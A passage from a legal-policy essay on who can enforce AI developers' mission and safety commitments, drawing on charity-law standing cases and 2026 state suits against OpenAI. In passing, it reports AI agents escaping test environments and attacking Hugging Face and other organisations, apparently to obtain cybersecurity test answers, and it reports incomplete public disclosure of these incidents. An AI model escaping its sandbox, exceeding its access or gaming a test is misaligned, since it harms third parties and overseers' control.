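Public officials can also investigate before they accuse anyone. California's attorney general can subpoena a company's records without filing a lawsuit. In the opening example, the attorney general could find out whether the developer ran its test and drop the matter if it did. A private plaintiff normally has to sue first and wait to get records through discovery, and by then the accusation is public and both sides are paying lawyers.

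These advantages depend on an official who has enough staff to notice a breach and enough independence to act on it.

### Charity regulators and the Hershey sale

In most American states, few people besides the attorney general can sue over a charity's purpose, so charities offer a long record of how officials enforce the law when almost no one else can. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016), the first systematic study of that enforcement, analysed the law in 56 American jurisdictions, surveyed every state and territorial office that oversees charities, and drew on interviews with officials. Nearly a third of states and territories had less than the equivalent of one full-time lawyer or staff member on charity oversight, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Many States Don’t Have a Full-Time Charity Regulator, Report Says*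 (2016). The offices that did enforce the law dealt most often with fundraising abuses, and less often with whether a charity was still pursuing its purpose.

Offices with more staff seem to enforce more. A later analysis of the same survey, the Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?*, found that they did a wider range of outreach and enforcement work. But the institute acknowledges that the survey did not measure how much enforcement each office carried out. The staffing figures are also a decade old, and the pressure on regulators does not seem to have eased since. In *Charitable Oversight* (Atkins, Goldman and colleagues, 2025), a group of regulators described a growing number of nonprofits and new challenges to their authority. The OpenAI Foundation answers to California and Delaware, so national averages are only indirect evidence of how well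 anyone oversees it.

An attorney general with enough staff may still act for the wrong reasons. In July 2002 the trustees of the Milton Hershey School Trust, which pays for a school for needy children in Pennsylvania, announced that they would sell the trust's controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. They wanted to diversify because more than half of the trust's assets were in Hershey stock. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor. He opposed the sale because it would harm the local community, and the trustees gave up the plan after he obtained a preliminary injunction.

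Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated the cost of blocking the sale with an event study. This method compares a stock's return on the days around an announcement with the return predicted from the market's movement and the stock's past behaviour. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what investors thought the news was worth. Hershey's stock jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the sale and fell to $65.00 after the trustees abandoned it. Klick and Sitkoff found an abnormal return of more than 25% for the announcement and almost −12% for the cancellation. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. About $850 million of that loss fell on the trust, and so on the children it serves.

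The study's $2.7 billion figure counts only shareholders' losses. It leaves out what workers would have lost if a buyer had closed the factory, and Fisher said he was protecting people like them. He argued in court that "the public is the ultimate beneficiary of all charitable trusts", a claim that Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* attacks as a reversal of basic trust law. Pennsylvania's legislature took his side within months and told trustees in such cases to consider the effect on the community.

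Stock prices can't show why Fisher blocked the sale, but his incentives are clear enough. The people of Hershey could vote for him in November, while the school's future pupils could not. In the formula p·g + d > c, an official's private gain includes votes, and some of those votes come from being seen to fight, whatever the court decides. Fisher may have been sincere. The worry is that a sincere official and an opportunistic one would both have blocked the sale, and nobody representing the children's interest in a richer trust could have stopped either of them.

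### The conditions on OpenAI and the first complaint under SB 53

OpenAI is also a valuable company controlled by a charity, and its 2025 reorganisation gave two attorneys general unusual bargaining power. OpenAI needed Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates, not to oppose the plan. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection in October 2025, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

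Under the terms the officials obtained, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the commercial company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. That is stricter than the balancing Delaware ordinarily asks of public benefit corporations. The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order precautions, up to halting a model's release. OpenAI must also give the officials advance notice of major changes in its governance.

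Jennings and Bonta can go to court if OpenAI breaks these terms, while other people can only write to them. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* describes one such letter, which the coalition EyesOnOpenAI sent a week after a jury rejected Elon Musk's suit over the same restructuring. The letter concerned a contract for OpenAI to buy computing equipment from Cerebras Systems, which listed OpenAI's chief executive, its president and another director among its investors. The coalition called this evidence of self-dealing and asked Bonta to investigate, to compel OpenAI to produce documents, and to confirm that the structure he had approved was strong enough to supervise the executives. The last request was awkward for Bonta, because officials have some reason not to declare an arrangement they approved a failure.

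Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the state law. The first public accusation under it came within six weeks of its taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the safeguards that the framework requires at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

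OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It said the extra safeguards apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker model already led the world in benchmarks of autonomous work, and that a company with an unclear rule should clarify it before a release.

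This was a reasonable dispute for a court to settle. It depended on the meaning of one passage and on whether some proxy tests were good enough. A judge could have answered the first question fairly easily but would have struggled with the second. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Bonta did sue OpenAI nine months later, but over a different event.

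His silence had a legitimate purpose, since a company under investigation may be innocent. But it also meant the Midas Project could not tell whether the office had rejected its reading of the framework, was still gathering evidence, or had never assigned anyone to investigate.

### The suits and inquiries of 2026

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
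| June | Florida | Sued OpenAI and Altman; asked in September for a temporary injunction | No ruling reported on the injunction |
| August | 15 states | Sent OpenAI a letter of demands | Five of the signatories sued in October |
| October 14 | Eight states | Filed separate suits against OpenAI | Pending |
| October 14 | Federal Trade Commission | Demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic | Inquiry, no charges announced |
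| October | European Commission | Requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic | Assessing the replies |
| November 16 | California | Sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | Pending |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. In April, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT advised a gunman who killed two people at Florida State University. In June, he filed a civil suit under the state's consumer protection law. Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company concealed serious risks* reports that Uthmeier accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings, misleading users about ChatGPT's dangers and collecting minors' data without meaningful parental oversight. OpenAI said that its models had repeatedly urged the alleged gunmen in two shootings to seek real-world support, and that it had cooperated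 with the police.

The two sides then spent the summer disputing which court should hear the case. *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (Breckenridge, 2026) recounts that it went to a federal judge in July and that the state asked for its return. *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in mid-September that the judge had sent it back. Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the circuit court in Highlands County, in rural central Florida, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, to keep minors off ChatGPT, and to restrict the chatbot's use of first-person language. Altman had just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down, and Uthmeier used this against him. "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast," the state argued in its motion, according to *Stop calling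 it safe* (Stan, 2026).

No private plaintiff has asked for an order much broader than the one Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier is seeking against OpenAI. The company does not build separate models for Florida, so an order from a court in Highlands County would govern what it could develop for the whole world. Uthmeier answers only to Floridians, which weakens the usual argument for letting only public officials sue, that one accountable official will weigh everyone's interests.

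By then the states had a second reason to act. In July, AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction) got out of a testing environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face noticed the attack and told OpenAI.

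Fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August. They told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show the testing was safe. They also suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Such a letter isn't binding, but it warns the company that destroying documents could be held against it later.

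On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, they coordinated the filings but avoided a joint case because they wanted local juries. They mainly claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and exposing minors to harm. Arizona's complaint, which is typical, alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by failing to secure its test environments and hiding the hacking that followed. It also includes claims about addictive design and unlicensed medical and legal advice. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data, and injunctions that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specified safeguards.

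So in practice, a developer can face several public enforcers with different priorities. At least ten states, including Florida and California, were suing OpenAI by the middle of November, and each judge could order different safeguards. Anthropic is not a defendant in any of these suits, although it disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during tests in the summer, and it has drawn inquiries from the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission. The complaints about ChatGPT and children explain part of that difference, but not California's choice of defendant, because California sued only over security.

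California Attorney General Bonta announced his investigation in September, served a subpoena on September 30 and sued on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI removed protections from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies, which is close to the breach SB 53 was written to punish.

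The complaint's cover page also cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance statute, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Both allow a court to order a company to change what it does, whereas SB 53 lets the attorney general seek only a penalty. Four days before this complaint, four nonprofits had used the Unfair Competition Law against OpenAI and four other developers in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

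The penalties are harder to compare because the total depends on how a court counts violations. Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single breach of SB 53. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the penalty could be far larger. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, at $1,250 for each misleading communication about its pelvic mesh implants.

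During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed 27 incidents. A charity reading OpenAI's announcements would have learned of about a third of them. Yet the state also had trouble getting information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the alleged obstruction as a central part of the case. If a company can resist an attorney general with subpoena power, a small nonprofit should not expect discovery to be quick or cheap.

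The federal and European inquiries have not gone as far. The Federal Trade Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic each run to more than 50 pages and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The European Commission's AI Office asked both companies for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

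Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in sales. That is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. But the act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that it might treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment, which would bring them under the act. Some lawyers doubt that the act covers the escapes. If they are right, the Commission, which can impose the largest fines, will have no power over testing, the stage at which the summer's attacks happened.

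### Are officials too slow?

Officials moved fast once an attack had happened. Fifteen states had written to OpenAI within about six weeks, eight had sued within three months, and California had sued within four. By contrast, states sued tobacco companies decades after the harm began, and opioid companies years after. The record also doesn't look like industry capture. Of the ten attorneys general suing OpenAI, eight are Republicans and two are Democrats, including Bonta, who had negotiated with the company a year earlier and let its restructuring go ahead.

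Officials waited for harm before they sued. Florida sued after two shootings, and the October and November suits drew heavily on the Hugging Face attack. The Midas Project's accusation concerned a safeguard that was allegedly missing before anything had gone wrong, and it produced no announced result in the months when it might have mattered most. Enforcing the framework in February may not have prevented the July attack, since GPT-5.3-Codex was a different model and the agents in July ran on experimental versions that OpenAI had not released. But both cases concerned the danger of a model skilled at hacking acting without adequate supervision, and a public investigation in the spring might have led OpenAI to look harder at its test environments.

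Officials have good reasons to wait for an incident before they sue. An incident provides a victim, evidence that a jury can understand and a rough measure of the harm, none of which a skipped test provides. With limited staff, it is also sensible to pursue harms that have happened before ones that might. Waiting works well for most consumer protection, because the first few victims of a bad product are usually a small share of the people it could hurt. It works badly for the risks that safety commitments are mainly about, because the first incident could be a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes, which enforcement is mainly meant to prevent.

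The 2025 restructuring is the clearest exception, since Jennings and Bonta imposed safety conditions before any agent had attacked anyone. They could do so because OpenAI needed their agreement. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model without anyone's permission, so an official has to learn of a breach and choose to spend money on it. This difference suggests that slow enforcement has less to do with officials' character than with whether they or the developer must act first.

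Quiet enforcement may also be more common than it appears. Bonta's office doesn't confirm investigations, and a call from an attorney general can change a company's plans without leaving a public trace. If this happens often, officials are less reactive than the public record suggests. But outsiders can't check, and enforcement they have to take on trust is much less accountable.

Outsiders with a right to sue would probably have acted sooner on GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project made its accusation within about a week of the release, using documents that anyone could read. Outsiders would have had no advantage on the July attack, because the warning signs were inside OpenAI, and even the company says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Private suits could therefore add most where outsiders can see both the promise and the breach.

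### When officials misuse their power

Public enforcers benefit from publicity, as charities do. Uthmeier promoted his motion in a video on X, and Bonta announced his suit in the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta also discussed the suit in his weekly newsletter, writing that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety". Six of the eight states that sued on October 14 elect their attorneys general in midterm years, and the election was 20 days away. As with Hershey, the timing does not prove motive. California filed two weeks after the election, and the states had strong evidence. But the timing of the October suits is a reason to doubt that only private plaintiffs sue for their own ends.

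In the most serious dispute over misuse, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. It did so after Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still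 stood in mid-November.

Officials used a security power to punish a developer for limiting the dangers of its own models if the California court was right, or made a defensible judgment about a supplier that wanted a say in military operations if the appeals court was right. Letting outsiders sue to enforce safety commitments would not have changed either outcome, because the Pentagon was not accusing Anthropic of breaking such a commitment.

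Anthropic could at least challenge the decision, since American courts will hear a company that an official has acted against. They are much less willing to hear people who object that an official has done nothing. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they have no power to review a federal agency's refusal to enforce the law, and attorneys general have similarly wide discretion under state law. The Midas Project therefore cannot contest the attorney general's silence the way a developer can contest a suit it considers abusive.

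## Why does charity law keep most outsiders out of court?

Charity law has long dealt with outsiders in the Midas Project's position. American courts still refuse to hear most of them, but over the past sixty years some courts have allowed suits by directors, donors and a few people with unusually close ties to a charity.

### Why the attorney general sues for the public

If a trustee misspends a grandchild's inheritance, the grandchild can sue as the trust's beneficiary. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a changing group within it such as the sick or the poor, so the claim belongs to no particular person. English common law made the attorney general responsible for suing, and American states kept that arrangement.

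Judges could have let any member of the public sue as well, but they have not, mainly because they fear that charities would be harassed. *Standing to Sue in the Charitable Sector*, a 1993 article by Mary Grace Blasko and colleagues, describes the worry that people with no stake in a charity would constantly bring vexatious suits against it. A charity pays its lawyers with money meant for its purpose, so even a suit that it wins leaves less for the people the plaintiff claims to be protecting.

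The risk that lawsuits will drain charitable funds depends on the size of the charity. California had more than 110,000 registered charities with over $850 billion in assets, according to attorney general's office figures cited by Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) in *Turner v. Victoria*. That is an average of about $7.7 million each, though most have far less because a few hospitals and universities hold much of the total. A $5 million legal bill would take almost two-thirds of the average charity's assets. It would take 0.004% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group, which was worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025. The risk to charitable funds is therefore a good reason to protect a food bank from outsiders' lawsuits, but a weak reason to protect the OpenAI Foundation. A suit could still burden OpenAI in other ways, such as by delaying a share sale.

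### Directors and trustees

The leading American case on who else may sue concerned a change of mission. In 1961 the board of the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, a California charity with more than $1.5 million in assets, took steps to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three of its 26 trustees sued. They argued that donors had given the money to train osteopaths, who put special emphasis on the muscles and skeleton and on treatment by manipulation. California's attorney general had reviewed the change, decided that it would not harm the public interest, and maintained that only he could bring such a case.

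Justice Traynor (1964), in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, allowed the trustees' suit to proceed. He reasoned that an attorney general may never hear of misconduct at a charity, may not know the charity well enough to see why it matters, and may be too busy to act unless the harm to the public is serious. A charity's trustees are few, are responsible for running it, and are best placed to notice a breach, so the fear of harassing suits does not apply to them.

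Traynor also found that the attorney general had used the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purpose it received them for, and serving the public interest in some other way is not enough. Under that rule, a charity founded to make AI safe could not switch to giving away medical software because an official thought the public would benefit just as much. Traynor left aside a separate doctrine that lets courts change a charity's purpose in some circumstances. If the three trustees had not sued, no court would have corrected the attorney general's mistake.

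Justice McComb dissented, pointing out that the statute named only the attorney general, that a majority of the board is supposed to run a charity, and that people had relied for ten years on an earlier decision against private suits. California's legislature later sided with the court's majority. Section 5142 of the Corporations Code, enacted in 1978, lets the following parties sue over a breach of charitable trust: the charity itself or a member acting in its name, an officer, a director, the attorney general, a relator, and anyone with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets. A reversionary interest is a right to get property back if the recipient breaks a condition. The list does not include users, rivals or other charities.

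When a director sues, the board can respond by getting rid of the director. Debra Turner sat on the board of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, which her late partner had created. His disinherited son threatened to challenge the trust that funded the foundation, and the other four directors backed a settlement that cost $15 million, including taxes. Turner sued them in May 2017. At the board's election that November, the four nominated and seconded one another, nobody nominated her, and she lost her seat. A trial court and an appeals court then held that she could not continue the case because she was no longer a director.

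California's Supreme Court unanimously reversed them. Guerrero noted that the statute requires a person to be a director to "bring an action", while the law on shareholder suits covers actions that are "instituted or maintained". She added that the appeals court's rule would let directors accused of wrongdoing end a lawsuit by voting out the person who had filed it. She rejected the defendants' proposed exception for directors removed in bad faith because a plaintiff can rarely prove why colleagues voted as they did.

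This protection covers only directors who file before they leave. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and when he returned days later, three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. They had not sued, so the decision in Turner's case would not have helped them. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, has proposed a broader rule in its restatement of the law of charitable nonprofits. Under that rule, a former director could sue if the board removed them for trying to fix the problem they are suing over.

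Insiders are therefore the easiest private plaintiffs to justify, but there may be none who want to sue. Charity boards are usually small and choose their own successors, so a board that drifts from its mission will tend to recruit people who agree with the drift.

### Donors

For most of the twentieth century, the law generally did not let donors sue over how a charity used a completed gift. The American Law Institute publishes restatements, which are summaries of American law that courts often follow but do not have to. Its 1959 Restatement (Second) of Trusts allowed an attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest to sue to enforce a charitable trust. Section 391 expressly excluded the settlor (the person who created the trust) and the settlor's heirs.

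A New York case did much to weaken that rule. In 1971 R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, promised St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre. The hospital used part of the first payment to buy a building in Manhattan for the rehabilitation programme. Smithers stopped giving in 1978 because he thought the hospital was ignoring his terms, and completed the gift in 1983 after it promised to follow them. In March 1995, just over a year after he died, the hospital announced that it would sell the building and move the patients into a hospital ward.

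His widow, Adele Smithers, demanded to see the accounts. The hospital resisted, then disclosed that it had been moving money from the endowment into its general funds. She told the attorney general, whose investigation led the hospital to return nearly $5 million, though not the income the money would have earned. In 1998 the attorney general agreed to let the hospital sell the building and put only $1 million of the proceeds into the endowment. Adele Smithers sued two months later, and the attorney general asked the court to dismiss her case.

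While her appeal was pending, a newly elected attorney general reopened negotiations with the hospital, which this time agreed to devote all the net proceeds to the purposes of the gift and to restore the lost income. The attorney general then argued that Mrs. Smithers had no standing and that the new deal gave her all the relief that was appropriate. In 2001, Justice Ellerin held in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* that the donor's estate could sue. She noted that the hospital had also closed its detoxification unit without telling the attorney general, who learned of it months later from the widow's court papers.

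The two deals are unusually good evidence of what a private plaintiff can add, because the attorney general's office settled the same dispute twice, once with an active lawsuit against the hospital and once without. The change of attorney general may explain part of the difference, but the new attorney general had reason to reconsider the dispute only because Mrs. Smithers had continued the case.

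California's best-known donor case involved a smaller gift with clearer terms. In 2000, a foundation gave UCLA $1 million for a professorship in heart and chest surgery. Under the agreement, the money would go to the University of California, San Francisco if UCLA broke the conditions. The foundation alleged that UCLA appointed someone unqualified despite objections from the foundation and the state attorney general.

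In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), Justice Vogel had to decide whether a donation was a conditional gift or a charitable trust. A recipient that breaks a condition loses the gift, whereas a court can order a recipient that breaches a trust to carry out its purpose. She held that the agreement set a condition, which a donor can enforce like a contract. She added that the donor would have had standing "in this type of case" even if the agreement had created a trust, and lawyers have argued since about which type of case she meant.

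In 2012 the American Law Institute reversed its position and said that a settlor may sue to enforce a charitable trust. Section 94 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts allows this because society has an interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and in better enforcement. But another section excludes gifts made outright to a charitable corporation for its general purposes, a limit the law professor Evelyn Brody noted in *From the Dead Hand to the Living Dead*, a 2007 article on donor standing. Someone who gives $1,000 to an AI safety charity would usually have no right to sue under section 94, but someone who gives $1 million for one specified research programme probably would.

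California law is still unsettled. OpenAI (2025), asking a federal court to reject Elon Musk's claim as a donor, argued that the UCLA case covers only donors who kept a reversionary interest, meaning a right to get the gift back. It cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California decision in which the court called it well established that settlors without one cannot sue. In January, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, followed the newer restatement and ruled that Musk had standing. She pointed out that UCLA's donor would not have got its money back either, because the money would have gone to another campus.

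### Should donors be able to sue?

Scholars as well as courts are divided over the change in the law. In *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* (2005), the law professor Iris Goodwin found that nearly all modern American authorities denied standing to a donor who had made a restricted gift to a public charity without keeping a right of reversion. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Enforcement of Charitable Gift Restrictions* describes the later loosening of the rule as considerable but inconsistent.

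One argument for letting donors sue is that a large donor knows what the charity promised, often receives reports on how it uses the money, and cares enough to complain. Mrs. Smithers, for example, found the missing money before the attorney general knew there was a problem. Another argument is that people may give more if they can enforce a charity's promises.

Critics object to the "dead hand", the control that past owners keep over property they have given away. A charity has to adapt, and a donor's wishes from 1971 may be a poor guide to treating alcoholism in 1995. The public has also paid for part of the gift. At a tax rate of 37%, a fully deductible gift of $10 million costs the donor $6.3 million, and the other $3.7 million is tax that the government does not collect. On this view, a donor who took the deduction has no better claim to run the charity than the taxpayers who covered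 the rest. A donor who wants control can write a condition into the gift, as UCLA's donor did.

A charity may have a handful of directors but a million donors, and if every donor could sue, the harassment problem would return. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law journal article on the UCLA case, describes a conflict between making charities honour the terms of gifts and protecting them from vexatious suits by minor donors. The Restatement avoids much of this conflict by excluding general gifts, since most small donors attach no terms.

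That compromise seems sensible for ordinary charities but works less well for mission commitments, because a donor can enforce only the terms of a particular gift, while the public has an interest in the charity's whole purpose. It also favours wealthy donors, since charities rarely negotiate terms with small donors.

### People with a special interest

Courts sometimes hear people who are neither directors nor donors if they have a special interest in the charity. In the California Court of Appeal's *Hardman v. Feinstein* (1987), a case about art museums, the judges wrote that such an interest must be "special and definite". Blasko and colleagues read the American cases and found that judges were weighing five things:

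- how extraordinary the charity's act was, and how drastic a remedy the plaintiff wanted
- whether there were signs of fraud or misconduct
- whether the attorney general was available and effective
- who the charity was meant to benefit, and how the plaintiff was connected to it
- other circumstances particular to the case.

The fourth factor has often been decisive. In *Alco Gravure v. Knapp Foundation* (1985), New York's highest court let employees of certain companies sue when a foundation created for their benefit planned to dissolve and give its assets away. The employees were a small, identifiable group, and the foundation was about to disappear. In the California case *San Diego Etc. Boy Scouts v. City of Escondido*, Boy Scouts and Girl Scouts claimed that the city held land in trust for scouts in their area. Ault (1971) wrote that the attorney general's right to sue is not exclusive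 and that courts may allow "other responsible individuals" to act for a charity.

According to the law firm Severson, a California court also limited special interest standing to irrevocable charitable trusts, which their creators can no longer cancel. In that case, the court dismissed a suit by a regional Narcotics Anonymous group against the organisation that holds the fellowship's copyrights in trust.

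OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, not a small, identifiable group. The hospital network in the opening example could show that it depends on a developer's models, but so could thousands of other customers, and the charity does not exist to serve any of them in particular. The safety charity could show expertise but no personal connection. The broader a developer makes its mission, the fewer people can claim a special interest in it. The other factors favor standing, since giving up a commitment to safety would be an extraordinary act and an attorney general may have approved the structure under challenge. The test is flexible enough that a bold judge could let a safety charity sue, but a plaintiff could also spend a year arguing about standing before the court considered the breach.

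### Asking permission to sue

Some legal systems let a wider group apply to sue, and an official screens the applications. In California, a person who sues this way is called a relator. The applicant writes to the attorney general and serves the application on the proposed defendant, which has 15 days to object. If the attorney general agrees, the relator must provide a $500 undertaking, a guarantee toward any costs or damages the defendant wins, and pay all the expenses of the case.

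The attorney general controls the case throughout and can take it over or drop it at any stage. The relator needs approval to change the complaint and must send the office a copy of every paper filed. Guerrero thought this procedure a poor substitute for suits by directors, because supervising relators takes staff time and few people may want to pay for a case they don't control. It is also unclear whether a relator who wins can recover lawyers' fees. In the earlier formula, the relator's cost c stays high and the private gain g remains zero.

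A relator can make up for an attorney general who lacks the money to sue, but not for one who has been captured or has made a mistake. For example, the office that approved OpenAI's restructuring would also decide whether a relator could challenge how the restructuring has worked out.

England and Wales also require permission, but a judge there can overrule the regulator. Under section 115 of the Charities Act 2011, a charity's trustees, the charity itself or any "person interested" can start proceedings about how the charity is run, as can two or more local residents if it is a local charity. They all need an order from the Charity Commission, the national regulator, though the attorney general does not. The Commission should normally refuse if it could deal with the matter using its own powers. If it refuses, the applicant can ask a High Court judge for permission.

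The English rule covers insiders as well as strangers, whereas California lets a charity's directors sue without permission. In *Muman v Nagasena* (1999), a fight between factions over a Buddhist temple, the Court of Appeal explained that the rule's purpose is to stop charities from wasting their money on internal disputes.

There seem to be no published figures on how many people ask for permission and how many get it under either system. In the osteopathic college case, the attorney general told the court that he had not granted the trustees relator status, and OpenAI reported that Musk applied for it and was refused. Without overall figures, nobody can tell from individual cases like these whether officials mainly screen out bad cases or also block good ones that would embarrass them.

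### When the donor becomes a competitor

Suppose someone gives a nonprofit AI developer $10 million for safety research, leaves its board and later founds a rival company. The nonprofit then spends the money on a commercial product. The donor has a real grievance but also stands to profit from any disruption a lawsuit causes.

| Rule | Could this donor sue? | Does the rivalry matter? |
|---|---|---|
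| Attorney general only | No | No |
| Directors may sue | Only if the case began before the donor left the board | Not to standing |
| Donors need a reversionary interest | Only if the gift agreement included one | No |
| Restatement (Third), section 94 | Yes, if the gift created a trust for a specific purpose | No |
| Special interest factors | Uncertain | A judge could consider it |
| California relator procedure | Only with the attorney general's permission | The attorney general could refuse because of it |
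| England and Wales | Only as a "person interested", and with permission | The Commission or a judge could consider it |

Under the rules that give donors a firm right to sue, that right depends on the gift, regardless of what the donor has done since. The drafters were probably thinking of people like Mrs. Smithers, who had nothing to gain from the hospital's troubles. Gonzalez Rogers likewise did not discuss Musk's ownership of a competing AI company when she ruled on his standing.

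One of the courts' standard answers to the worry that plaintiffs will sue to harass also fails here. Guerrero noted that any money a director wins goes to the charity, so a plaintiff has little reason to bring a bad case. But this doesn't reduce d, a competitor's gain from burdening the defendant.

Only the rules that allow some discretion can take rivalry into account, and each has a drawback. An attorney general might refuse to let a rival sue for good reasons or to avoid an awkward case, and a judge applying five loose factors is hard to predict. It would be simpler to screen competitors' suits more closely but leave the donor's underlying right in place, since a rival may be the only donor with both a restricted gift and the money to enforce it.

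### Has wider standing led to harassment?

Courts have argued about harassing suits for at least sixty years with almost no data. When the defendants in Turner's case warned of vexatious litigation, Guerrero replied that few former directors have suits pending, that they were responsible for the charity when they filed, and that they recover fees only if they win. These arguments are plausible, but they don't include a count of lawsuits.

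Weak evidence suggests that letting more people sue has not led to a flood of lawsuits. California has let trustees sue since 1964, and Guerrero, who reviewed the law in 2023, cited no pattern of abuse. One legal database lists 18 later cases that cite the UCLA opinion, fewer than one a year. But when a charity pays to settle a threatened suit, there is no published opinion, and harassment would be most likely to work in those settlements.

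The famous cases don't show that the plaintiffs who got into court deserved to win, either. Judges decided standing in all four before trial, when they had to assume that most of the plaintiff's allegations were true. The Smithers case is a partial exception, because the hospital had already returned nearly $5 million.

More than thirty states have adopted versions of the Uniform Trust Code, in different years. Section 405 of this model law lets the person who created a charitable trust (the settlor) sue to enforce it. Researchers could compare the years before and after each state's adoption to see how many suits charities faced, how many the plaintiffs won, and how much the charities spent on lawyers. No such study seems to exist, so courts and legislatures have widened standing without knowing whether the harm they feared was common.

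## What did Musk v. OpenAI show about a rival as enforcer?

*Musk v. OpenAI* was the first case over an AI developer's mission to reach trial. The plaintiff, Elon Musk, was a donor whose right to sue depended on the newer, wider standing rules. He also owned a competitor of OpenAI.

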